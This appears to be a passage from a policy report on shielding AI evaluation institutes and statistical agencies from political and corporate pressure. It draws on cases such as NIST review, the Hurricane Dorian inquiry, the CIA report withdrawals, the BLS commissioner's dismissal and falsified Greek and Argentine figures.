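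An ombudsman could use routine checks to hide the fact that someone had complained. Suppose an institute completes 12 evaluations a year and the ombudsman examines the drafts, test logs and correspondence of four, without saying why. Three might be chosen at random and the fourth because of a complaint, and the director would not know which. The ombudsman would also sometimes find a problem that nobody had dared to report. For this to work, the institute would have to keep every draft and a written reason for each substantive change. After the 2020 dispute, Zulauf told leaders to avoid spoken instructions such as "ODNI says to do it this way." An institute whose staff report informally to a White House office would need the same rule.

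The ombudsman would need authority to investigate capture by companies as well as politicization. An evaluator might complain that a manager had dropped a test because the company objected, or had softened a result to secure access to the next model. To investigate, the ombudsman would need to see the institute's messages to the company and to the ministry, and to question former officials. Testing before a launch may last only a few weeks, so the ombudsman would need to give at least a preliminary answer to a complaint about a draft within days.

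In a small team, the complainant's identity will sometimes get out, however careful the ombudsman is. Zulauf lists ways an agency can pressure analysts without dismissing them, such as worse assignments, less travel and poor performance reviews. New employees are even more exposed, as the experience of the American institute's probationary staff showed in 2025. An institute could require someone outside the complainant's chain of command to approve any dismissal, transfer or poor review for a year or two after a complaint. But the approver would have to know who complained, so complainants should be able to choose between this protection and anonymity.

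## What can a review board catch, and who checks the reviewers?

An ombudsman usually has to wait for a complaint, but a review board can read a report before release or grade it afterwards without one. An outside panel can investigate once someone complains. Reviewers are good at finding conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. They seldom find political pressure unless they can see the drafts and question the people who applied it. Leaders can also use a review to get rid of analysis they dislike, and critics say this happened at the CIA in February 2026.

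### NIST's editorial review

NIST employees need approval from an internal Editorial Review Board before they send a scientific or technical manuscript to a publisher. The group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a board member typically read each manuscript, and then the board's chair makes a quick final check. NIST expects the review to ensure that the data support the conclusions, that the paper is complete and unbiased, and that each measurement comes with an estimate of its uncertainty.

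Five readers should catch most mistakes in a table. They are less likely to notice pressure on the authors, because the group leader and the division chief are in the chain of command that such pressure would usually come through.

It is unclear whether the US center's model evaluations go through this review. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, has no named authors or NIST series number and does not mention editorial review. CAISI published its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as a web page. The board's rule covers manuscripts that go to a publisher, and neither evaluation did. An older NIST page required review of all official writing, but NIST has since changed its policy. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey meant to find out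 what staff thought of the changes.

Another of the board's rules allows NIST to evaluate commercial products only under a formal agreement, yet CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from a public website, with no sign of an agreement with Z.ai. The agreement may be with another government agency, or CAISI may be exempt. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, warned that judging particular AI systems would give people a reason to influence the results, a problem NIST's traditional measurement work had largely avoided.

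Both evaluations have small problems that a careful reader might have caught. The GLM-5.2 report has 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so either the date is wrong or someone changed the text later. CAISI updated the DeepSeek page a day after releasing it, without noting what had changed. According to its *Publishing Multiple Versions*, NIST distinguishes corrections from new editions in its numbered publications and marks withdrawn ones on the cover.

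A more serious question is whether the American models got the same prompt as GLM-5.2 on the mathematics tests. The GLM-5.2 report does not make this clear. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10 percent lower without it. GLM-5.2 finished within three points of the best American model on all three tests, so the answer could change the comparison.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the DeepSeek results, and it reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders cannot repeat all of its work. On a public software benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private to stop developers from training on it, the model trailed by 34. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 34 points reflect the model or a flaw in the test,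 but an internal reviewer with access to PortBench could.

The center's guidance on methods gets more outside scrutiny than its conclusions about models do. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

### Do graders agree with one another?

Staff in the office of the Director of National Intelligence use a detailed scoring guide to grade finished intelligence reports against the standards in ICD 203. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people using the guide would give the same report the same grade. They found no earlier systematic test, although the standards were more than ten years old. The intelligence agencies' own research arm paid for the study.

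The researchers recruited 15 people who had or were studying for graduate degrees, mostly in the humanities, and who had experience marking essays. In a two-hour training session, the raters graded sample reports, argued over their differences and agreed on how to read the criteria. Each rater then graded the same 64 reports alone over four days. The reports dealt with four invented intelligence problems. The grading guide covered eight of the nine tradecraft standards, leaving out consistency with earlier judgments because the invented problems had none.

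Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters.

| Raters whose marks were averaged | Agreement | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good, barely |
| 6 | 0.768 | Excellent |
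| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

Averaging helps because the raters' quirks partly cancel out. With one rater, 0.366 of the variation comes from the reports and the other 0.634 is noise. Averaging three raters divides the noise by three, to about 0.211, so agreement should rise to about 0.366 ÷ (0.366 + 0.211) = 0.63, close to the 0.608 in the table. Dropping the standard on visual information, which the raters applied very inconsistently, raised the figure for three raters to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the size of the group.

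The raters also complained about what the guide rewarded. Some thought a report could earn marks just for putting its information under separate headings. One described a report that scored very well without addressing the question. Another pointed out that an analyst who stated a probability without explaining it got a "fair," while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake did worse. Analysts who expect to be graded this way may explain less.

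The raters were new to the guide, and experienced intelligence reviewers might agree more often, but real reports are harder to grade than answers to a self-contained puzzle. The study measured only agreement, and three reviewers with the same prejudice would agree with each other. Still, an institute that relies on one reviewer per report should not put much trust in the grade.

Graders also see only an agency's finished work. In 2020 the director's standards staff found no politicization in the published election reports, but the ombudsman found it in the drafts and emails. If a leader had stopped the reports, the standards staff would have had nothing to grade.

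### The Hurricane Dorian inquiry

On 1 September 2019, President Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama and other states harder than expected. Twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham correctly tweeted that Alabama would see no impacts from the storm. But five days later, its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), called the office's tweet "inconsistent with probabilities from the best forecast products available at the time" (Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. agency violated science policy by backing Trump hurricane tweet, report finds*).

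NOAA, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross called Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, before NOAA issued the statement, according to an Associated Press story on Click2Houston.

NOAA's scientific integrity officer received four complaints in three days. The complainants included the agency's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean, and a former head of NOAA, Jane Lubchenco, according to the American Institute of Physics. The officer decided an outside body should investigate and hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonpartisan organization that advises on government management.

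The academy's panel rejected the allegation that NOAA's instructions to staff about dealing with the media had broken the integrity policy, but it upheld two others. It found that Jacobs and his communications director, Julie Roberts, had violated the policy by failing to consult the Birmingham forecasters about the statement and by the way they developed and issued it. The panel concluded that they had acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It also said the statement appeared to result from "strong external pressure," as quoted by Borenstein of the Associated Press.

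In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, Volz (2020) accepted all three findings on 15 June 2020, nine months after the complaints. He ran NOAA's satellite service, so he was ruling on the acting head of his own agency. Having an outside panel's report probably made that easier.

The panel could not investigate the people who had pressed for the statement, because NOAA's policy covers only NOAA's people and the panel had no access to several others who were heavily involved. Jacobs and Roberts had thought the statement was a bad idea and had twice recommended removing the reference to the Birmingham office, but they released it with the reference still in. The inquiry therefore found fault only with these two officials, and not with anyone who had pressed them to issue the statement. The House science committee also wanted to interview Commerce staff, but the department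 had not met its requests when the findings came out, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Expresses Concern Over Assessment into Alleged Violation*.

NOAA accepted the findings. Jacobs denied breaking the policy, and McLean regretted that nobody had recommended a penalty for Jacobs. Roberts had already moved to another part of the Commerce Department. Volz made ten recommendations. One was a written agreement that NOAA would own the scientific content of severe-weather statements, while Commerce could comment on policy. Another was to arrange for the department's inspector general, or another agency, to investigate political leaders whom NOAA could not.

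Volz also wanted the Commerce Department to adopt a scientific integrity policy that covered its own leadership. Almost four years later, NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) still listed the department's policy number as "TBD" in its references.

As of March 2024, NIST's rules barred political interference in the design, conduct and reporting of research. Officials could not suppress or alter findings for political purposes or unreasonably delay their clearance, and scientists could review the scientific content of any document that relied heavily on their work. NIST may have revised these rules since. If they still applied in June 2026, NIST managers who carried out the order to stop publishing CAISI's assessments could have been in the same position as Jacobs, unless security concerns justified the halt. The White House officials who reportedly gave the order would have been out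 of reach, as the Commerce officials were in 2020.

People outside government can also ask NIST to correct information it has published, and a company that disliked a finding might try this. Agencies should show their draft replies to the White House budget office before sending them, according to guidance described in NIST (2019). The office is supposed to check whether the reply follows the rules for such requests, but this review also gives the White House an early view of any dispute over a finding.

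### The CIA withdrawals and the Global Trends draft

On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports from the previous decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members come from outside the intelligence agencies, had picked out the 19 after reviewing about 300 reports. The CIA's deputy director had then led a second review, which reached the same conclusion. The CIA retracted 17 of the reports and revised two, according to New York Times figures cited in Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026).

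Ratcliffe argued that the CIA had to correct its record when it found bias. The CIA (2026) released redacted versions of three reports as examples. They covered women's role in recruitment by white extremist groups, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. The third dates from July 2020, during Trump's first term.

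Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending back reports like these for years because they contained no intelligence, according to KION's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026). *CIA Yanks 19 Docs Compromised By Leftist Activism* (2026), in the conservative magazine The Federalist, makes the most specific charge, that the report on LGBT activists advocated new academic programs at universities in the region. If so, that was a real fault, because analysts are not supposed to recommend policies.

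Critics objected mainly to the reviewers. Trump had named new members to the advisory board (Stieber, 2026, *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias*). Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted intelligence professionals to make such judgments and warned that a politically appointed body appeared to be "dictating what analysis is acceptable" (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* reports that several former intelligence officials read the three released reports and questioned the grounds for withdrawing them. It also expresses concern that analysts would learn which conclusions were safe.

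Curlee goes slightly too far in saying that Ratcliffe offered no evidence, since anyone can read the three reports. But three of 19 is a small sample, and the director's side chose it. The Federalist, which supported the withdrawals, reported that it was unclear how the reviewers had selected the 300 reports. If they had searched for reports on race, gender and sexuality, they could have found 19 weak ones without showing that the CIA leaned in any direction. In a fairer test, the reviewers would have included reports whose conclusions the administration liked, and at least three people would have graded each report separately. The CIA could then have published the grades.

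The other case involved an unpublished draft. In 2025 Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job was to write a report on global trends every four years. ODNI said her team had carefully reviewed the draft of the 2025 edition and found that it violated tradecraft standards to advance a political agenda that ran counter to "all of the current President’s national security ..."

A draft that promoted policies would have broken the standards. But a forecast can be politically independent and still be unwelcome to the president. A report that predicted serious harm from one of his priorities might be serving its purpose. ODNI's fact sheet does not identify which standard the draft broke or quote an offending passage.

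### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026 to support its enforcement of the AI Act. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, and each close partner such as Norway, must have between one and three members on the panel, and at least 80 percent of members must come from these countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The three-member cap makes it hard for one government to fill the panel with its own people, but it could also keep out a better-qualified fourth candidate from a country with many AI researchers.

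Members may not work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). The ban ends with the term, so on its own it would not stop a member from hoping for a job with a provider afterwards. The members recommend a chair by simple majority, and the Commission may then appoint them.

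The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on matters such as which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Its formal alerts can prompt the Office to evaluate a model, but it cannot order an evaluation. In December 2026 the panel was six months old, too new to show how it would behave if the Commission wanted to leave a powerful company alone.

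### Who should appoint a board, and should it be able to block a finding?

These bodies differ in who chose the reviewers, what the public can see, and what the reviewers can do.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What the public can see | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's editorial board | NIST; two of the five readers are managers | The finished paper | Can block a manuscript |
| Dorian panel | The National Academy of Public Administration, which NOAA's scientific integrity officer had hired | The findings, with written objections from those involved | Could only make findings and recommendations |
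| CIA review | The president appoints the advisory board | Three of the 19 reports, redacted | Flagged reports, which the director then withdrew or revised |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission, within national limits | Members' declarations of interest | Can advise and send alerts |

A leader who appoints every member of a board can usually get the review he wants. Long, staggered terms would help. If a board had nine members serving nine-year terms, with one term ending each year, a president would normally fill only four seats in a four-year term. This would work only if the president could not dismiss the other members. Dividing the appointments between, say, a legislature and a national science academy would make the board even harder to control, though neither is free of politics.

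The appointing body also has to know what the members own and who pays them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticize the panel for naming its donors but publishing no declarations of its members' interests. They prefer the European Medicines Agency's practice of putting its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They also want a standing committee with rules on when a member must step aside, because a declaration reveals a conflict without removing it.

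Tucker and colleagues also complain that the UN panel played down its disagreements. Its 40 experts presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. A dissent about an AI model could be much more useful than that disclaimer. If two of five reviewers thought the evaluators had spent too little time on elicitation to conclude that a model could not help build a weapon, a minister should know before relying on the finding. Publishing the reviewers' reasons also makes a political review easier to recognize, as the ODNI fact sheet shows.

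The hardest choice is whether the board should be able to block a report. NIST's board can, and an institute whose mistakes can move markets has good reason to fix errors before release. But anyone who controls a board with that power can quietly suppress a finding. It is probably safer to let reviewers delay a report for a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, and after that only attach their objections. The institute would sometimes publish a mistake despite those objections, but readers would see them. The delay has to be short. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated only 22 days after the model came out, and a review lasting several months would hold back the finding until after people had decided whether to use the model.

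## How do statistical agencies protect their figures, and have the protections held?

Statistical agencies regularly publish figures that can embarrass a government, such as job losses, inflation and government borrowing. They protect these figures mainly with rules about timing and authority. An agency sets its release dates long in advance, gives very few people early access, announces changes of method before they affect the results, and makes these decisions without a minister's approval. In the United States, there is no evidence that anyone has falsified the jobs figures, although the president dismissed the official in charge of them. Greece prosecuted the statistician who corrected its deficit figures. Argentina's government published false inflation rates for almost nine years, even though economists had exposed them early on.

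### The American rules

The American rules grew out of a dispute in 1971. Labor Secretary James Hodgson twice described the employment figures more favorably than the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had, then canceled the bureau's press briefings. President Nixon was recorded talking about replacing the commissioner with "a political person," according to The American Prospect's *Dispatches From Trump's War on Information* (2026). Congress responded by holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate. The White House budget office issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, as the Office of Management and Budget (2008) recounts.

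Directive No. 3 covers the statistics most likely to move markets, currently 35 series, including those on jobs, inflation and economic growth. Most of its rules come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). Each agency must publish the next year's release dates by the end of the current year and release its figures at one or two fixed times of day. It should release monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the period they cover. It may change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must explain why. If a president held back a bad figure until after an election, the public would therefore be able to see the delay.

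The president receives the figures through the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers as soon as they are available. The agency may show them to others no more than 30 minutes before release, on conditions its head sets. Reporters used to spend those 30 minutes writing their stories in a locked room. The Department of Labor came to see this as unfair because some news organizations were using the time to prepare data for trading companies.

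After an agency releases its figures, only its own technical staff may comment at first. For decades, other executive branch officials had to wait an hour. Some of them thought the rule was outdated, according to Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022). COPAFS, a council of statistical associations, defended the rule in its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19*, arguing that the wait matters more now that politicians can reach the public without going through the press. The Office of Management and Budget compromised in its *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024), which cut the wait to 30 minutes.

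The directive also limits how an agency can change its own figures. An agency that plans to change the method for a monthly or quarterly series must announce the change at least three reports before it takes effect, which prevents it from switching methods at the last minute to avoid an unwelcome result. It must label figures as preliminary or revised and publish routine revisions only on the regular schedule. If the revisions keep going in the same direction, it must correct the bias. Every three years it must evaluate each series, including the size and direction of all revisions.

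Two other directives widen these protections. Directive No. 4, from 2008, applies similar release rules to other federal statistics and requires agencies to issue their own policy-neutral press releases. Directive No. 1, from 2014, requires departments to let their statistical agencies decide what to collect, which methods to use, when and how to publish, and whom to hire.

Congress put the core of Directive No. 1 into law in 2018. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act gives statistical agencies four duties: to produce relevant and timely information, to be credible and accurate, to be objective, and to protect the people and businesses that supply data. Other federal agencies must "enable, support, and facilitate" this work. The Office of Management and Budget's "Trust Regulation," *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), turns these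 duties into more detailed rules for 16 agencies and the departments above them. Two of the 16 belong to the Commerce Department, but NIST is not on the list.

The weak point in this system is the budget office, which is part of the Executive Office of the President. It writes the directives, reviews the agencies' evaluations and can grant exceptions to the rules on release dates, early access and revisions. A president could ask it to loosen any of these rules. Repealing the 2018 law would take an act of Congress, but the law leaves most of the detail to the budget office.

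### Britain's regulator and the UN principles

Britain has made its statisticians more independent of ministers. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament. The Authority includes the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the main economic figures, and the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks official statistics from all departments against a Code of Practice. The 2018 edition of the Code gave chief statisticians sole authority over methods and over the content and timing of releases. It also called for release dates to be announced at least four weeks in advance.

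The 2007 act let ministers write the rules on pre-release access, and in 2008 they allowed themselves and their officials to see figures up to 24 hours before publication. The ONS ended pre-release access to its own figures in July 2017, after the National Statistician concluded that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefits. The British chancellor now normally learns the inflation rate when it is published. In the United States, the president can still see the jobs report the evening before its release.

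The regulator relies mainly on public criticism. In 2017 the Authority's chair, David Norgrove, accused Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, of misusing official statistics by claiming that Britain would regain control of £350 million a week on leaving the EU. Johnson rejected the criticism and kept defending the figure. The regulator also belongs to the same Authority as the ONS, the country's largest producer of statistics, so criticizing the ONS means criticizing a sister office. Independence has not guaranteed good data either. In October 2023, without any interference from ministers, the ONS had to suspend its usual employment estimates because too few households were answering its survey.

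The United Nations has ten *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which its statistical commission adopted in 1994 and its General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under these principles, agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, explain them, and give everyone equal access to the results. They may object when somebody misuses their figures. The UN cannot enforce the principles, and Argentina was a member throughout the years it falsified its inflation rate.

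### One jobs report, from payroll to publication

On 4 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit for Congress, describes how the bureau publishes these monthly reports.

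The job count comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate from a separate survey of households, which the Census Bureau conducts. The employer survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which employ roughly a quarter of the workforce, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*. For November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked each employer how many people were on its payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. On the bureau's usual timetable, the job count then passed through these stages.

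| When | What happens | Who can see the national figure |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 13 to Monday 30 November | Employers send in their payroll numbers by telephone or online | Nobody, since each employer knows only its own |
| By Wednesday 2 December | Staff combine the answers, adjust for the season, and estimate the effect of businesses opening and closing | The staff involved and then, once the numbers are final, the commissioner |
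| Thursday afternoon, 3 December | White House economic officials receive a copy and write a summary for the president | Those officials and the president |
| Friday 4 December, from 8:00 a.m. | The agency may give others a copy under its security conditions | Anyone it has admitted |
| 8:30 a.m. | The BLS publishes the report | Everyone |
| 9:00 a.m. | Other executive branch officials may start to comment | Everyone |

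William Beach, whom Trump chose as commissioner in his first term, told CNN that the numbers are already "locked into the computer system" when the commissioner first sees them on Wednesday (NBC News). AP's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* reports that White House officials sign confidentiality agreements before they get copies of the figures.

The same report also revised the two previous months, cutting September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000 (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026). The bureau revises each month's figure twice because many employers answer late. In 2024 it had data from about 60 percent of participating employers at the first release and about 90 percent by the third. Each February it also corrects the survey against state unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97 percent of all jobs, in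 what is called the benchmark revision.

One month can therefore have several official figures. The bureau first estimated that employers added 187,000 jobs in July 2023. It revised this to 157,000 and then to 236,000, and two benchmark revisions changed it to 184,000 and then to 148,000. Before the benchmark, a monthly figure has a margin of error of about 130,000, so the true change in November 2026 could easily have been from a loss of 136,000 to a gain of 124,000, a range that includes the economists' forecast of 90,000.

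### Early releases

The release timetable has failed several times, sometimes through simple error. On 15 May 2024, a contractor who was supposed to start moving files at 8:00 a.m. started at 7:58. New software bypassed a block that should have prevented this, and the inflation figures appeared on the bureau's website at 7:59, 31 minutes early. Users of 72 internet service providers had access to them before the official release. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026) also describes two other failures in 2024. During a 34-minute delay in August, staff gave revisions to job figures to people who telephoned or emailed, and earlier in the year they had told a small group of users about inflation methods before telling the public. The bureau has since blocked its systems from copying files to the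 public server before 8:30.

Software can't stop a president who receives figures early from publishing them. On the evening of 8 January 2026, President Trump posted a graph showing that businesses had added 654,000 jobs since the previous January and that governments had cut 181,000. The graph included December figures that were not due for release until the next morning. "When people give me things, I post them," he told reporters. A White House official told CBS News that the disclosure was inadvertent and that the White House was reviewing its procedures.

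A former BLS employee told The American Prospect that the acting commissioner had then threatened to end the White House's early access if it happened again. The two sides blamed the fact that only the first page had carried an embargo notice, and agreed to print one on every page. The threat was brave, but the commissioner may not have been able to carry it out, because Directive No. 3 lets the agency set conditions for other people but says it "will" provide the figures to the president.

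Six weeks later, about half an hour before the release of weak growth figures, Trump blamed them on Democrats and the previous year's government shutdown. He was supposed to wait until half an hour after the release to comment. Former commissioner Erica Groshen told the AP that early disclosure can in theory lead to fines or even jail, but that past offenders have usually received light punishments.

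None of these incidents changed a statistic, but they may have given some people an advantage in the markets, and the president's posts let him describe the economy before anyone else could read the report. Britain's practice of giving ministers no early copy of ONS figures would have prevented both.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025, the BLS reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its May estimate from an original 139,000 to 19,000 and its June estimate from 147,000 to 14,000, according to The Journalist's Resource. Later that day, Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of manipulating the figures.

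The accusation is hard to believe because McEntarfer would have seen the numbers two days before publication, after her staff had finished them. She was also the only political appointee in the agency, which collects most payroll data electronically from companies. "There's not like one person in a room who can manipulate things," said the economist Aaron Sojourner, quoted in Briefly's *Reliability of jobs data*. A bureau that wanted to flatter or embarrass a president would have done better to leave its first estimates alone. The bureau has revised its monthly figures since 1982 as late answers come in, although revisions this large are unusual.

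The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times each published nine articles about the dismissal in four days, by the American Statistical Association's count. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination about two months after the firing, when some Republicans objected. Deputy commissioner William Wiatrowski ran the agency in the meantime. In September, employees at a rally outside the Labor Department said they produced data according to law and statistical practice, "not partisan whim" (NPR's *You can trust the jobs report, Labor Department workers urge public* (2025)). The department's inspector general began auditing the bureau's difficulties in collecting its jobs and inflation data, according to Fortune (2025).

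The figures published after the dismissal are the best evidence of whether it intimidated the bureau. On 9 September 2025 the bureau announced a preliminary benchmark revision that removed 911,000 jobs from the year to March, which brought new attacks from the White House (Quartz). In February 2026 it lowered its count of jobs at the end of 2025 by more than a million and cut average monthly growth for that year from about 50,000 to 15,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*. Wiatrowski published these revisions after seeing his boss lose her job over smaller ones.

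In January 2026 Trump nominated Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was on loan to the White House. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August. That morning the bureau had published its largest downward monthly revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal, Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance, with the supporting research. The reported loss of 6,000 jobs came four months into his term.

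The firing probably did more harm to trust than to the numbers. In a survey for the American Statistical Association, the share of Americans who said they trusted federal statistics fell from 57 percent in June 2025 to 50 percent in February 2026. The results vary from month to month, so the firing may not explain all of the drop. Distrust has also spread to the president's opponents. After a surprisingly strong jobs report in September 2026, the Democratic writer Nellis (2026) called it a lie told two months before an election in *They're Lying About the Jobs Numbers*, and cited the firing as a reason to disbelieve it.

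He could now point out that the bureau cut September's job gain almost to zero a month after the midterms. But the third estimate for September always comes out with the November report, whose date the bureau had set a year earlier. Without a fixed schedule, it would be much harder to answer him.

The bureau has also weakened in ways that have little to do with falsification. It has lost about a fifth of its staff, and more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It collects fewer prices and has stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history, because of that year's 43-day government shutdown. Between 2015 and 2025, the response rate fell from 87 to 69 percent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent for employers. The bureau used to promise that it could reliably detect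 a change in unemployment as small as 0.2 percentage points, but now promises this only for changes of at least 0.3 points.

Some of these problems are much older than the current administration. But in 2025, before the firing, the Labor and Commerce Departments also abolished three advisory committees that had given outside experts a regular chance to question the bureau's methods. GAO found that the bureau had no plan to replace them. All 14 specialists GAO interviewed still agreed that the bureau's methods followed accepted statistical practice.

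### Greece and the corrected deficit

In 2009 the Greek government told the EU to expect a budget deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP that year. After an election in October, a new government raised the estimate to 12.5 percent, and by April 2010 the official figure was 13.6 percent. Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford, and the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund had to rescue it.

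Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF for about two decades, took over Greece's new statistical agency, ELSTAT, that August. In November he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent, partly because EU accounting rules required him to count several loss-making public enterprises as part of the government. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had questioned Greek figures for years but accepted this one without reservation.

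Georgiou's opponents, including a member of ELSTAT's board, accused him of exaggerating the deficit to justify spending cuts. The accusation was odd because 9.9 of the 11.7 percentage points between the first deficit figure and the last had appeared before he started work, and the first rescue loan and its conditions were already in place. Prosecutors still charged him in 2013 with a crime that could carry a life sentence. Greek courts dropped and revived the case several times before it ended in 2019 without a conviction.

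In 2017 a court gave Georgiou a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the deficit figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. The European Statistics Code of Practice gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases, so the court treated his use of that authority as an offense. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair hearing because its highest court had not dealt with his request to refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

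The earlier false figures had lasted so long because outsiders had little to compare them with. A deficit depends on accounting decisions, such as whether a railway company counts as part of the government, and a few officials can make those decisions in private. Greece had also used complicated currency deals to make its debt look smaller. Eurostat could ask questions and publish its doubts, but it gained real powers to audit a country's accounts only in 2010, after the crisis had begun.

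### Argentina and the price index

In early 2007, Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistical institute, INDEC. Officials loyal to the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, took control of the index. For the next several years, the official inflation rate was usually around 8 to 10 percent, while private economists estimated 20 to 25 percent.

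Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist, tested Argentina's official inflation rate by collecting prices every day from the website of a large supermarket there from October 2007 to March 2011. He did the same in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. His online index came close to official inflation in those four countries, but in Argentina it rose nearly three times as fast as the official index. Without the comparison, the government could have argued that supermarket websites were a poor guide to prices in general.

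Yearly differences add up. Prices double in less than four years at 20 percent inflation, but rise only 36 percent in four years at 8 percent. The government saved money, at bondholders' expense, on bonds whose payments rose with the official index. The false index also distorted other statistics. INDEC used it to set the poverty line and reported that 4.7 percent of people were poor in the first half of 2013. In 2016, under new management and with new methods, it reported 32.2 percent. The economy had changed in the meantime, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

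Moreno fined private economists who published their own estimates, typically 500,000 pesos each (then more than $100,000). Opposition members of Congress responded by publishing an average of the private estimates under their own names, because parliamentary immunity protected them from fines. Some provinces also kept producing price indexes that showed much higher inflation than INDEC's. In 2013 the IMF formally censured Argentina for its data, the first time it had done this to any member.

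By then few people believed the official index, and unions bargained over wages using other figures. But INDEC went on publishing unreliable numbers until a new government took office in December 2015. INDEC then stopped publishing the index for several months and released a new one in June 2016. The IMF lifted its censure that November.

### How much tampering could go unnoticed?

Shoppers could check Argentina's inflation rate against the prices they paid, so the fraud was obvious almost at once. Greece's deficit was much harder to check. American job figures are in between. No private firm can count every job, but state unemployment insurance records cover nearly all of them, and state governments collect those records for their own purposes.

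A rough calculation suggests that the benchmark would expose large manipulation of the jobs count but not small manipulation. If someone at the BLS secretly inflated each month's reported job growth by 100,000, the count would be 1.2 million too high after a year, or nearly 0.8 percent of the roughly 158 million jobs in the country. That is well above the correction of February 2026, which was unusually large at 0.5 percent. Adding 20,000 jobs a month would produce an error of 240,000 after a year, or about 0.15 percent. Nobody would find this suspicious, because the bureau's target is an average benchmark revision of less than 0.4 percent.

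A single false report would be even harder to detect from the numbers. An extra 100,000 jobs in one month is within the ordinary margin of error. If someone added them to the figure for September 2026, just before the midterms, the first full comparison with the state records would be the preliminary benchmark due in late summer 2027, and the final one would follow in February 2028. The culprit would also have to falsify the next two monthly revisions, because otherwise the extra jobs would disappear as late survey responses came in.

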